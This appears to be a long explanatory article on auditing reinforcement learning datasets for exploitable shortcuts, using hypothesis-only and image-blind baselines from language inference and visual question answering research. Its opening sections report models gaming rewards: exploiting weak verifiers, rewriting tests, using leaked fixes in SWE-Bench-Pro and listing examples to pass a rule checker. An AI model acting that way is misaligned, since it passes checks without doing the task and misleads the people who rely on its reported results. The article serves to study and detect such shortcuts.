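# Auditing reinforcement learning datasets for exploitable shortcuts with partial-input baselines

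## The problem: reward that can be earned without doing the task

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. Developers use it to improve large language models at mathematics and programming, and more recently at office work done through software tools. It requires a dataset of tasks, each with an automatic way of deciding whether an attempt deserves a reward. A model may find a way to earn the reward without doing the task, and training reinforces that behaviour just as it would reinforce real work. In interviews with the research group Epoch AI, people who build and use these datasets consistently named robustness against this failure as a mark of quality.

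In the 2010s, researchers working on language and images found an earlier form of this problem, with labels in place of rewards. Models could answer a large share of the questions in well-known datasets without the part of the input that the questions were about. The researchers devised tests to measure that share, and those tests also work for reinforcement learning with some changes.

### How the training works

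The model being trained is usually called the policy, a rule that turns an input into an output or a series of actions. The verifier is the program or model that checks an output and assigns the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which an automatic check, such as answer matching, replaces the learned reward model used in earlier methods.

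DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a well-known case. The training program draws a question from the dataset and has the policy write 16 separate outputs in response. The verifier scores each one. The program then works out an "advantage" for every output, which compares it with its siblings:

advantage = (reward of this output − mean reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

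Each update to the policy makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. The program then draws new questions and repeats the process. After 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, the policy's accuracy on a hard high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

If 4 of the 16 outputs earn a reward of 1 and the other 12 earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each rewarded output then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each of the others about −0.58. All four rewarded outputs get the same advantage, whether they contain a careful derivation or a lucky guess. If all 16 outputs earn the same reward, the numerator is zero for each of them and the policy learns nothing from that question.

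### What the reward depends on

For a mathematics problem, the DeepSeek verifier compares the final answer with a stored one. For a programming problem, it runs the code against test cases. The only other reward is for following the required format, and the developers deliberately put no constraint on the reasoning. They also avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in large training runs. A fixed rule is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, but the verifier checks only the final answer or code.

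Tasks for agents, which act through tools over many steps, work in much the same way. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents and gives a reward of 1 if the shop's or airline's database ends in exactly the right state and the agent's messages contain the required information. Yao, Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 might not be enough to show success. For instance, an agent could process a return without first getting the customer's confirmation, which the company's rules require, and the final database would look the same.

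The reward therefore mostly does not depend on how the model reached its answer. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) collected outputs with correct final answers and had a language model grade the reasoning that led to them. On one group of problems, the reasoning stayed poor for many examples throughout training, although the answers earned full reward. A model's grades are rough evidence, but *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports a similar result for problems with images. RLVR raised the accuracy of answers but did not change a stricter score that also requires the reasoning to support the answer.

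### A counting example

A dataset might contain 100 problems, each with a picture and a question about how many objects of some kind are in the picture. The verifier gives a reward of 1 for the right number and 0 for anything else. The right number is 2 in 55 of the problems.

A policy that ignores the picture and always writes "2" earns an average reward of 0.55. A policy that counts, but badly, and gets 55 problems right, spread evenly over the dataset, also earns 0.55. Developers usually follow training on a reward curve, a plot of average reward against training steps, and the two policies could produce the same curve.

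Average reward is even harder to interpret when a policy does the task on some problems and guesses on others. Suppose a policy counts correctly on 60 of 100 problems and writes "2" on the other 40, where the answer is 2 in the usual 55% of cases. The guesses add 22 correct answers, which raises the average reward to 0.82. Someone who sees only this average would think the policy can count on about four problems in five, when it can do so on only three in five.

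The training rule makes the problem worse. When the answer is 2, it reinforces outputs that guess as strongly as outputs that count. When the answer is 7, a policy that cannot yet count to 7 gets 0 on all 16 outputs, so no update follows and the habit of writing "2" goes unpenalized. Training starts to discourage the habit only once some outputs reach 7.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a general version of the point about the reward curve. The average reward is the probability of a correct response plus the probability of an accepted wrong one, and training responds only to the sum. The paper compares two worlds with the same verifier, one in which every accepted response is correct and one in which some are not. The full training record (prompts, outputs, rewards, even gradients) has the same distribution in both, so no monitor that relies on the record alone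 can tell them apart. The proof assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response and that nobody supplies outside information about correctness. A person who reads the outputs and finds nothing but 2s is supplying such information, because they know what the makers of the dataset wanted. In the counting example, splitting the score by answer would be enough, if someone thought to do it, since the constant policy earns 0 on the 45 problems where the answer is not 2 and the bad counter still earns about 0.55.

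### Shortcuts, artifacts and reward hacking

The intended task is what the makers of a dataset wanted a policy to do to earn the reward. A shortcut is a way to earn the label or reward without doing that task. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which illustrates it with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these pictures: shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and position. The network learned position. It did very well on new pictures made the same way, but fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around. Ordinary test data could not have exposed the rule, because they share the pattern of the training data.

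An artifact is a pattern in a dataset that comes from how the data was made and predicts the answer but isn't part of the task. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) popularized the term with a dataset in which paid workers had to write sentences that contradicted a given sentence. Many workers added "not" or "nobody", so negation became a clue to the label. Artifacts are one source of shortcuts, but a badly written verifier can also create a shortcut in a dataset without artifacts.

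Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns high reward through a flaw in the reward or environment instead of by doing the intended task. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a stand-in reward unhackable, relative to the true reward, if increasing the stand-in can never decrease the true one. The counting reward fails this test because a policy that counts correctly half the time can gain 0.05 in reward by switching to writing "2" and stop counting altogether. Unhackable rewards are very rare. Over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. Almost any practical reward is therefore hackable in principle, so it is more useful for an audit to measure how much reward is available, and to how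 simple a policy, than to ask whether the reward can be hacked.

A model can earn reward without doing the task even if it doesn't know that it is cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise sets aside the model's intent in its 2025 guidance on cheating in AI evaluations, because what matters for the validity of a measurement is whether the model violated the evaluator's intent.

### Four ways a shortcut gets in

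Real datasets can have skewed answers like those in the counting example. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that "2" was the right answer to 39% of the questions beginning "How many" in a popular dataset of questions about photographs. Answers can also be guessable when no single answer dominates. Random guessing on four-way multiple-choice questions earns an average reward of 0.25, and *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that rewarding correct guesses reinforces any faulty reasoning that came before them. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that even some complex problems have simple answers that a model can guess, and describes a filter that removes problems a model gets right within eight tries without any written reasoning.

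A different fault is a leaked answer, where the answer or a large hint is somewhere the policy can reach while it works. The counting dataset would have this fault if its pictures had file names like "three_cats". *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found such a leak in SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of software-repair tasks. The agents' computer environments still held the project's later history, including the official repair. Deleting only that history lowered the success rate of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 57.45% to 50.58%. The effect of a leak depends on whether a model looks for it. When explicitly told to inspect the history, two Qwen models scored 17 and 21 points higher than in the cleaned environments. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports the same fault in another set of repair tasks, where none of the eight models did better after the clean-up.

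Skewed or leaked answers let a policy earn reward for correct output, but a verifier may also accept output that is wrong. If the counting verifier only searches the output for the right number, a policy can write "1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9" every time and earn nearly all the reward. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes this trick in a checklist of faults to guard against. In programming, the problem commonly arises when the tests check too little, so code passes even though it "does not implement the intended function" (*Before the Model Learns the Bug*, 2026). A policy that can edit files may also rewrite the tests themselves. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case, in which tasks asked for a general rule, such as that trains carrying a red car go east. Some models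 instead listed the direction of each train in the examples, and a verifier that checked only those directions accepted the list.

Some cases fit more than one cause. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns nothing succeeds on 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. Some customers in these tasks ask for things the airline's rules forbid, so the correct final database is the unchanged one. One can equally call this a weak check, because the agent doesn't have to recognise and refuse the request, or a skewed set of answers, because "no change" is so often correct.

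The last cause is contamination. Language models first learn from huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, and that text may include a dataset's problems and their answers, which the model can then recall from memory. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. The model reproduced the missing text word for word in 54.6% of cases and reached the right answer in 53.6%. On a benchmark released later, the corresponding figures were 0% and 2%. Another model, Llama3.1-8B, correctly answered only 2.4% of the shortened MATH-500 problems. Skewed answers, leaks and weak checks are properties of the dataset that any policy can exploit, but contamination also depends on the model, so the same problems may be safe for one model and spoiled for another.

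The remedies for shortcuts differ widely: rebalancing the answers, cleaning the environment, strengthening the verifier, or writing new problems. If an audit reports only that "the dataset has shortcuts", the dataset's maker won't know which remedy to apply.

### Two tools and three questions

Older research provides two tools. One is the partial-input baseline, a model trained or prompted without a necessary part of the input to see how much of the score remains. In the counting dataset, this would mean hiding the pictures and keeping the questions. Suppose 20 of the 45 problems whose answer is not 2 ask about the legs of a dog or a table, and their answer is 4. A model that reads only the questions can then score 0.75. The floor, which is the score available with no input at all, is 0.55, so the extra 0.20 comes from the wording of the questions. Wu and colleagues apply the same idea to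 memory with their cut-off problems. For agents, the extreme version is a trivial agent, a fixed program that does nothing or always does the same thing.

The other tool is to edit the input slightly and see whether the output changes as it should. If we add a third cat to a picture of two cats, a policy that counts will change its answer, but one that always writes "2" will not. A contrast set is a group of examples made from one original by such edits. Goyal and colleagues built pairs on the same principle at scale. For a question about one photograph, they had people pick a similar photograph with a different answer, so a model that ignored the image would get at least one of the two wrong. Other edits should not change whether the output is valid. Helff and colleagues renamed the trains, so that a real rule would still hold but an output that only listed train names would fail.

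Auditors can use these tools to test whether a shortcut exists, whether a given model uses it, and whether training will teach it. The answers can differ. A partial-input baseline that scores 0.75 without the pictures shows that a model can earn reward without them, and a later section gives the formula for how much. A model given the pictures may still use them. Edited examples test directly whether it does, but only for the model tested and only for the cues that the edits change.

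Neither tool can establish what a policy will learn, because training can reinforce only behaviour that the policy already produces at least occasionally. A small shortcut that appears often in the sampled outputs may therefore spread more than a large one that never appears. This means the starting model and the training method matter as well as the dataset. Some prediction still seems possible. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) measured the errors of several flawed verifiers before training and used a short pilot run to see how often the reward was at its maximum. Together, these measurements predicted what kind of failure each verifier would cause, though the size of the damage varied between training set-ups.

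## Classifiers that never see the premise: evidence from language inference

In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives a premise, which is assumed to be true, and a hypothesis. It labels the pair as entailment if the hypothesis must also be true, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. Because the label describes how the two sentences are related, the hypothesis alone should rarely be enough to predict it. But in 2018, researchers found that simple classifiers could predict the label from the hypothesis alone for more than half of the examples in the two most popular datasets. This kind of partial-input test became known as a hypothesis-only baseline.

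### Sentences written to order

The larger of the two datasets, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), appeared in 2015 and contains about 570,000 sentence pairs. Its premises are captions of Flickr photographs. Its makers showed each caption to a paid online worker, who wrote three new sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. MultiNLI, a successor with over 425,000 pairs, was built the same way with premises from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other sources.

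One SNLI caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that at least three people are on the dock. The neutral one adds that she sells the sticks "to help provide for her family", and the contradiction is that she is "not taking money for any of her sticks". All three labels are correct, but someone who writes many such sentences quickly may fall into a routine of dropping a detail for entailment, adding a motive for neutral and inserting a "not" for contradiction. The wording of the hypothesis then reveals the label.

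### The four steps of the test

An auditor first chooses a part of the input to keep, one that isn't enough to do the intended task, such as the hypothesis in NLI. The auditor then deletes everything else from every example in both the training and test sets, but leaves the labels unchanged. Next, the auditor trains a new classifier from scratch on the reduced training set, scores it on the reduced test set, and compares the result with the floor, which here is the share of examples with the most common label.

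Lone hypotheses can also be given to an existing model without training it first, but a low score is then hard to interpret because the model has had no chance to learn the dataset's patterns. In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures. They then gave only the hypotheses to two language models, apparently without training them on the dataset. The models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were between 21% and 29%. Chomphooyod and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, since random guessing would give 33%.

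However, "neutral" is a reasonable answer to every example when the premise is missing. On a balanced dataset, always answering "neutral" gives an accuracy of 33% but an average F1 of only 17%, so a score in the twenties is weak evidence that the hypotheses carry no clues. A rule based only on length did better, scoring 39% on the main part of the dataset. It labels the longest of three hypotheses entailment, the middle one contradiction and the shortest neutral.

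### Two thirds of the labels without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier, on hypotheses alone. It treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and neighbouring word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with a baseline of 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on test examples from the same genres as the training data and 52.3% on examples from new genres, where that baseline was about 35%. Two other kinds of classifier gave similar results.

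To find the words responsible, they computed a quantity called pointwise mutual information (PMI) for each word and label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) ÷ (p(word) × p(label)) ] = log [ p(label given word) ÷ p(label) ]

The value is positive when a label is more common among hypotheses containing the word than among all hypotheses. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used the simpler quantity p(label given word). They found that 88% of the occurrences of "sleeping" in SNLI were in contradictions. About a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, so the word makes that label roughly 2.6 times as likely.

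"Sleeping" is a sign of contradiction because photo captions mostly describe people doing things that a sleeping person can't do. "Cat" is another, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. Entailed hypotheses often contain general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", or vague quantities such as "at least". Neutral ones tend to add adjectives ("tall", "sad"), superlatives or a clause with "because". Neutral hypotheses also tend to be longer than entailed ones. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer.

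The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. They illustrated the task with a caption about two dogs running through a field. The sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and the sample neutral sentence had puppies running "to catch a stick". These examples use a general noun ("animals"), mention the setting ("outdoors") and add a purpose ("to catch a stick"), all of which later turned up as clues across the dataset. But even the most revealing words are fairly rare, so the 67% accuracy comes from many small habits.

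### Easy and hard examples

If so many labels are predictable without the premise, a model that receives both sentences may get part of its score from the same clues. To estimate how much, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an easy subset, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a hard subset containing the rest. They then trained three leading models on the ordinary data, premises included. The best, DIIN, scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy subset and 72.7% on the hard one. On MultiNLI, it scored 77.0%, 87.6% and 64.1%, respectively.

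Later models narrowed the gap but did not close it. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) found that RoBERTa, a model pretrained on a large body of text, scored 91.7% on the whole SNLI test set and 82.7% on the same hard subset.

The gap suggests that models rely on the hypothesis, but easy examples may also be simpler in ways unrelated to shortcuts, and testing this reliance directly requires edited examples. The hard subset also contains shortcuts. It consists of the examples that one classifier, fastText, got wrong, so it can include clues that fastText can't pick up. *Don't Learn, Ground* (Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues, 2025) ranked hypotheses by how many words and phrases they share with the premise, a clue that no hypothesis-only classifier can use. In samples of fewer than 300 hypotheses from each subset, this crude method was more accurate on the hard examples than on the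 easy ones.

### Ten datasets, with four failures

SNLI and MultiNLI were collected the same way, so results on those two alone can't show how general the problem is. Poliak and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets, which they sorted by origin. In "elicited" datasets, people wrote hypotheses to fit a given label. In "judged" datasets, an automatic process supplied the pairs and people only labelled them. "Recast" datasets convert material from other language tasks. Their classifier was a neural network that read the hypothesis word by word. The table gives its accuracy on the test sets, except for MultiNLI, where the figure is for development data.

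| Dataset | Origin | Approximate pairs | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Elicited | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Elicited | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| JOCI | Judged | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| SciTail | Judged | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | Judged | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Judged | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | Judged | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
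| SPR | Recast | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | Recast | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| DPR | Recast | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six datasets. Its relative gains were largest on datasets whose hypotheses were written to order, and on SNLI it doubled the accuracy of that guess. Clues can also come from automatic edits. FN+ replaces a word in a sentence with a supposed paraphrase, and a bad replacement often breaks the grammar. In a sample of the classifier's correct answers, Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of the hypotheses labelled "entailed" were grammatical, compared with only 20% of those labelled "not entailed".

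The SPR result is different because general knowledge settles many of the dataset's hypotheses. They state properties of things in a sentence, for example that some experts were sentient or that a campaign was. The hypothesis-only classifier beat the best published model that used both sentences, which had scored 80.6%. Knowing that experts are sentient and campaigns aren't is part of understanding language, but it is still a shortcut if the dataset was meant to test inference from a premise.

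On the other four datasets, the classifier always predicted the most common label. These are the four smallest of the ten, so the failures may reflect too little training data rather than cleaner hypotheses. DPR makes this plausible. It tests what a pronoun refers to, with hypotheses such as "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient". A person can tell without the premise that this is more sensible than the version in which the people are obedient, yet the classifier did no better than chance. A low hypothesis-only score can therefore result from the classifier's limitations, and these baselines can miss artifacts in other ways too.

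Masatoshi Tsuchiya obtained similar hypothesis-only results in the same year. The method also worked on other tasks. According to *Beyond Leaderboards*, a survey of such tests by Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained reading-comprehension models on only part of the input, such as the passage without the question, and these beat the best full-input models on several datasets. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) cites a similar earlier finding on FEVER, a standard fact-checking dataset, where models given only the claim remained competitive with models also given the evidence.

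### When language models write the hypotheses

Dataset makers increasingly ask language models for text that crowd workers used to write. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, found many more giveaways in the models' text than in the workers', even though a language model doesn't get bored or hurry. They gave GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's workers had received, along with a third of SNLI's training captions. They then trained two hypothesis-only classifiers on each new dataset: Naive Bayes, which only combines the evidence of individual words, and BERT, a pretrained neural network.

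| Author of the hypotheses | Naive Bayes | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 64% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 86% |
| Llama-2 | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 96% |

Repetition is part of the explanation. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of them. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), a longer version of the study, restricted Naive Bayes to ten words per dataset. The classifier still exceeded 60% accuracy on all three machine-written datasets but barely beat always guessing the most common label on SNLI. The language models also seem to have picked up some human habits in stronger form. A Naive Bayes classifier trained on the crowd workers' hypotheses scored 82% on GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 64% on new ones from the workers. Some giveaway words came from the sample answers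 in the prompt, as the workers' "animals" and "outdoors" may have.

Models newer than GPT-4 and Llama-2 show the same tendency when they follow the same instructions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, had GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick write hypotheses for recent sentences from Wikipedia. When the prompt included MultiNLI's instructions and some of its examples, a simple classifier trained on MultiNLI's hypotheses labelled 65.5% of the new hypotheses correctly, compared with 54.3% of MultiNLI's own.

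A second prompt ruled out the best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions, and accuracy fell to 41.9%. With only 148 of these hypotheses, the margin of error is about eight points either way, so the true figure could be close to chance. But the classifier had learned its clues from MultiNLI, so it could not have detected new ones that the second prompt introduced. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis note that these hypotheses tend to be longer.

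### Training a model to ignore the clues

Someone who already has a flawed dataset may prefer to change the training instead of the data. The crudest way is to train without the examples that contain clues. Liu and colleagues searched SNLI for words and short phrases that point to one label. For instance, 85.2% of the hypotheses that mention "video games" are contradictions. They also built stricter test subsets, in which every such phrase points to the right label (easy) or to the wrong one (hard). Removing all training examples with a phrase that is more than 80% reliable left about two thirds of the data. ESIM, a model that uses both sentences, then improved from 68.2% to 70.9% on the hard subset, but fell from 97.6% to 92.1% on the easy one and from 87.6% to 86.2% overall. Lowering the threshold to 50% left only 4% of the data and shrank the gap between the subsets to under nine points,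 mostly because the model did much worse on the easy examples.

Product-of-experts debiasing keeps all the data. A 2019 paper by Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer applied it to dataset biases of this kind. One first trains a hypothesis-only model, then freezes it and trains the main model on the product of the two models' predictions:

p(label) ∝ p_hypothesis-only(label) × p_main(label)

Suppose the hypothesis-only model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.9 for "Nobody is sleeping", and the main model initially gives the three labels equal probability. If the correct label is contradiction, the product is 0.9 and the loss (the negative logarithm, which training tries to reduce) is 0.11. With no clue in the hypothesis, the loss would be 1.10. Learning what "nobody" suggests would therefore reduce the loss very little, so the main model learns much more from examples where the clue is absent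 or misleading. At test time, the main model runs without the hypothesis-only model.

Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, tried a variant on the whole of SNLI. Accuracy hardly changed, from 89.3% to 89.1%, while the share of examples on which the main model's prediction matched the hypothesis-only model's fell from 49.85% to 45.0%. The variant gives each example less weight in training the more confident the hypothesis-only model is, whether or not that model is right, and doesn't multiply predictions as its name suggests. It therefore also gives less weight to examples on which the hypothesis-only model is confident but wrong, which a true product would emphasize.

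The drop in agreement is also hard to interpret. The paper reports the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in the text and 45.8% in a table. Only the lower figure is consistent with the reported agreement, because two models that are right on 57.7% and 89.1% of the same examples must agree on at least 46.8% of them. But if the hypothesis-only model is right 45.8% of the time, even a perfect model would agree with it that often. The study suggests that this kind of debiasing reduces accuracy on SNLI only slightly, but it is much weaker evidence that the main model stopped using the clues. SNLI's test accuracy can't show whether it did, because the test examples contain the same clues as the training examples.

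### Why reading the examples doesn't help

A natural way to check a dataset is to read a sample of examples and see whether they are right. Proebsting and Poliak did this for 300 pairs from each dataset. They agreed with 94.3% of the labels in GPT-4's set and 92.7% of those in SNLI, so the GPT-4 data was slightly better by this check. Yet BERT could guess 96% of the GPT-4 set's labels without the premise. Someone who reads many contradictions in a row would probably notice how often they mention swimming, but few readers would notice that "person" and "individual" are signs of entailment, because nothing is wrong with the sentences that contain them. Gururangan and colleagues make the same point about SNLI, that artifacts are a fault in the distribution of examples and don't make any particular example incorrect.

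A similar pattern appears in MathNet-Retrieve, a benchmark that tests whether search models can find another statement of a given mathematics problem. A language model wrote the correct matches from one fixed prompt. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) trained a search model on pairs that a different company's language model had written from almost the same prompt. On the benchmark's easiest level, it beat a model trained on pairs from a computer-algebra program by 45 percentage points. On real duplicates, which were the same competition problems printed in two languages, the lead shrank to about 10 points, and both models did worse than before this training. Habibullah and colleagues write that such a pattern "lives in no particular item", so a filter that discards suspicious items can't remove it. Someone who reads a reinforcement learning dataset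 one task at a time could miss such a pattern for the same reason.

Counting across examples does work, and it takes little enough effort to do during a pilot. Chomphooyod and colleagues found words tied to particular labels in their pilot data and banned them from the final prompt. Another option is to change the workers' task. For the ANLI dataset, workers had to write hypotheses that fooled a strong model, and the simple classifier of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reaches only 42% to 43% on it. Deleting the offending examples afterwards is riskier. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it signals that the answer is not contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

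## Models that never see the image: evidence from visual question answering

In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives a photograph and a question about it, such as "What sport is this?", and gives a short answer. The photograph has the same role as the premise in language inference, so the natural partial-input baseline is a "blind" model that receives only the question. The first widely used VQA dataset, from 2015, had about 204,000 photographs and 614,000 questions, and ten people answered each question. Under the usual scoring rule, as given in *AdaVQA* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2021), an answer earns full marks if at least three of the ten people gave it, and partial marks if one or two did.

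The wording of a question often makes one answer likely, which researchers call a language prior. "2" is a frequent answer to "How many" questions, and "tennis" is right for 41% of "What sport is" questions. Answering "yes" to every question that starts with "Do you see a" scores 87%. The question writers could see the photograph, and they tended to ask about a clock tower only when there was one in it. Goyal and colleagues report that a blind model, which is given only the question, scored 48.2% on this dataset, compared with 27.4% for always answering "yes". The best model that was also given the photographs scored 60.4%, only 12 points more.

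### Two photographs for each question

Goyal and colleagues balanced each question separately, using the pairs of photographs described earlier, because making "yes" and "no" equally common across the whole dataset would not remove these priors. The answer to "Is there a clock" could still be "yes" 98% of the time and the answer to "Is the man standing" mostly "no", and a blind model would learn both. To pair each photograph, they used an image-recognition network to find the 24 most similar ones. A paid worker then chose one for which the question still made sense but the old answer was wrong, and ten other workers answered the question about the new photograph.

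For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable photograph among the 24, for instance because all the bananas were yellow. In about 9% of cases, the most common new answer was still the same as the old one. The finished dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million question-photograph pairs: 443,000 for training, 214,000 for validation and 453,000 for testing.

The table shows how several models scored before and after the change. The last three rows are for models that receive the photograph as input, and MCB had won the 2016 VQA competition.

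| Model | Trained and tested on original data | Trained on original, tested on balanced | Trained and tested on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.4% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% | 43.0% |
| Simple image model | 54.4% | 47.6% | 51.6% |
| HieCoAtt | 57.1% | 50.3% | 54.6% |
| MCB | 60.4% | 54.2% | 59.1% |

Every model except the constant answer lost six or seven points on the balanced test data. Training on balanced data recovered most of the loss for the models with images but little of it for the blind model. Some of this recovery came from having twice as much training data. When Goyal and colleagues cut the balanced training set to the original size, MCB reached 56.1% and the blind model stayed at 41.5%.

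A blind model can still get up to half of the paired questions right, and more of those without a proper partner, so a blind score of 43% does not by itself show that the balancing failed. Scoring whole pairs is more informative. HieCoAtt answered correctly for both photographs in 13.5% of pairs when trained on the original data and 17.7% when trained on the balanced data. Even after balanced training, it gave the same answer to both photographs in 49.4% of pairs, although the right answers nearly always differed.

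### Different answers in training and testing

VQA v2 weakened the priors, but those that remained were the same in the training and test data, so learning them still improved test accuracy. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, rearranged the existing questions to make the priors misleading. They grouped all questions with the same opening words and the same answer, such as every "What color is the" question whose answer is "white", and put each whole group into either the training set or the test set. They also made sure that nearly all the words in the test questions appeared in training. In one version of the resulting dataset, VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), the most common answer to "What sport" is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test.

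On the version of VQA-CP built from VQA v2, the blind model fell from 43.0% to 16.0% and MCB from 59.7% to 36.3%. The four models that saw the images scored between 34% and 41% on yes/no questions, below the 50% expected from random guessing. They must have been giving answers that were common in training on many questions where the image showed something else. The ranking of the models also changed, with SAN slightly ahead of NMN on the ordinary data but behind it on VQA-CP.

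The size of these drops does not measure how often the models ignored the image, because VQA-CP also heavily penalizes a model that looks at the photograph but falls back on the usual answer when the view is unclear, which is a sensible strategy on ordinary data. Agrawal and colleagues also built a model that recognizes objects separately from deciding what kind of answer the question needs. On VQA-CP, it scored 6.3 points higher than SAN, the model it was based on, but it scored 3.8 points lower on VQA v2.

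VQA-CP also created a new shortcut. Answers that are common for a type of question in the training set are rare for it in the test set, and vice versa. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) wrote a program that ignores the image and draws a random answer, favouring those that were rare in training for that type of question. It scored 83% on yes/no questions and 49% on number questions, above every published method they compared it with, but almost zero on all other questions. They found that many published methods exploited the same reversal, sometimes unintentionally, because VQA-CP has no validation set and researchers had tuned their models on the test set. They recommend holding out 8,000 training questions, for which the answer frequencies are not reversed, and testing the same trained model on both these and the test set.

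AdaVQA shows why this second test matters. Its training method requires a wider margin for answers that are rare for a given question type, and it raised three models' VQA-CP scores by about 15 points on average. Those rare answers become common in the VQA-CP test set, so the gain alone can't show that the models use the image more.

### Blind tests of recent models

Researchers can test today's models blind, without any training, by sending the question and leaving out the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 this way, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six benchmarks. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. They often described the missing image in detail, and their written reasoning looked much the same as when they had the image.

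A ratio of this kind gives credit for lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 40% on four-way multiple-choice questions with images and 25% without. It keeps 62.5% of its accuracy, although 25% is what random guessing would give. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, subtract chance from both scores:

blind retention = (blind accuracy − chance) ÷ (accuracy with images − chance)

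In the example, the result is zero. With a small open model, the real benchmarks BLINK and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse had nearly the same simple ratio (0.83 and 0.85) but corrected scores of 0.27 and 0.66, so much more of MathVerse can be answered from the text alone.

Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored markedly lower when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. Many benchmark makers also tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess when they look for questions that don't need one, so they probably miss some.

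As with hypothesis-only inputs, prompting a model shows only what it can already do. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-only model on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the held-out test questions, it beat all the leading models they tried, even though those models saw the X-rays, and it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Training a policy on a reinforcement learning dataset is similar, since the policy also has many chances to learn the dataset's patterns.

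### Training on the test set

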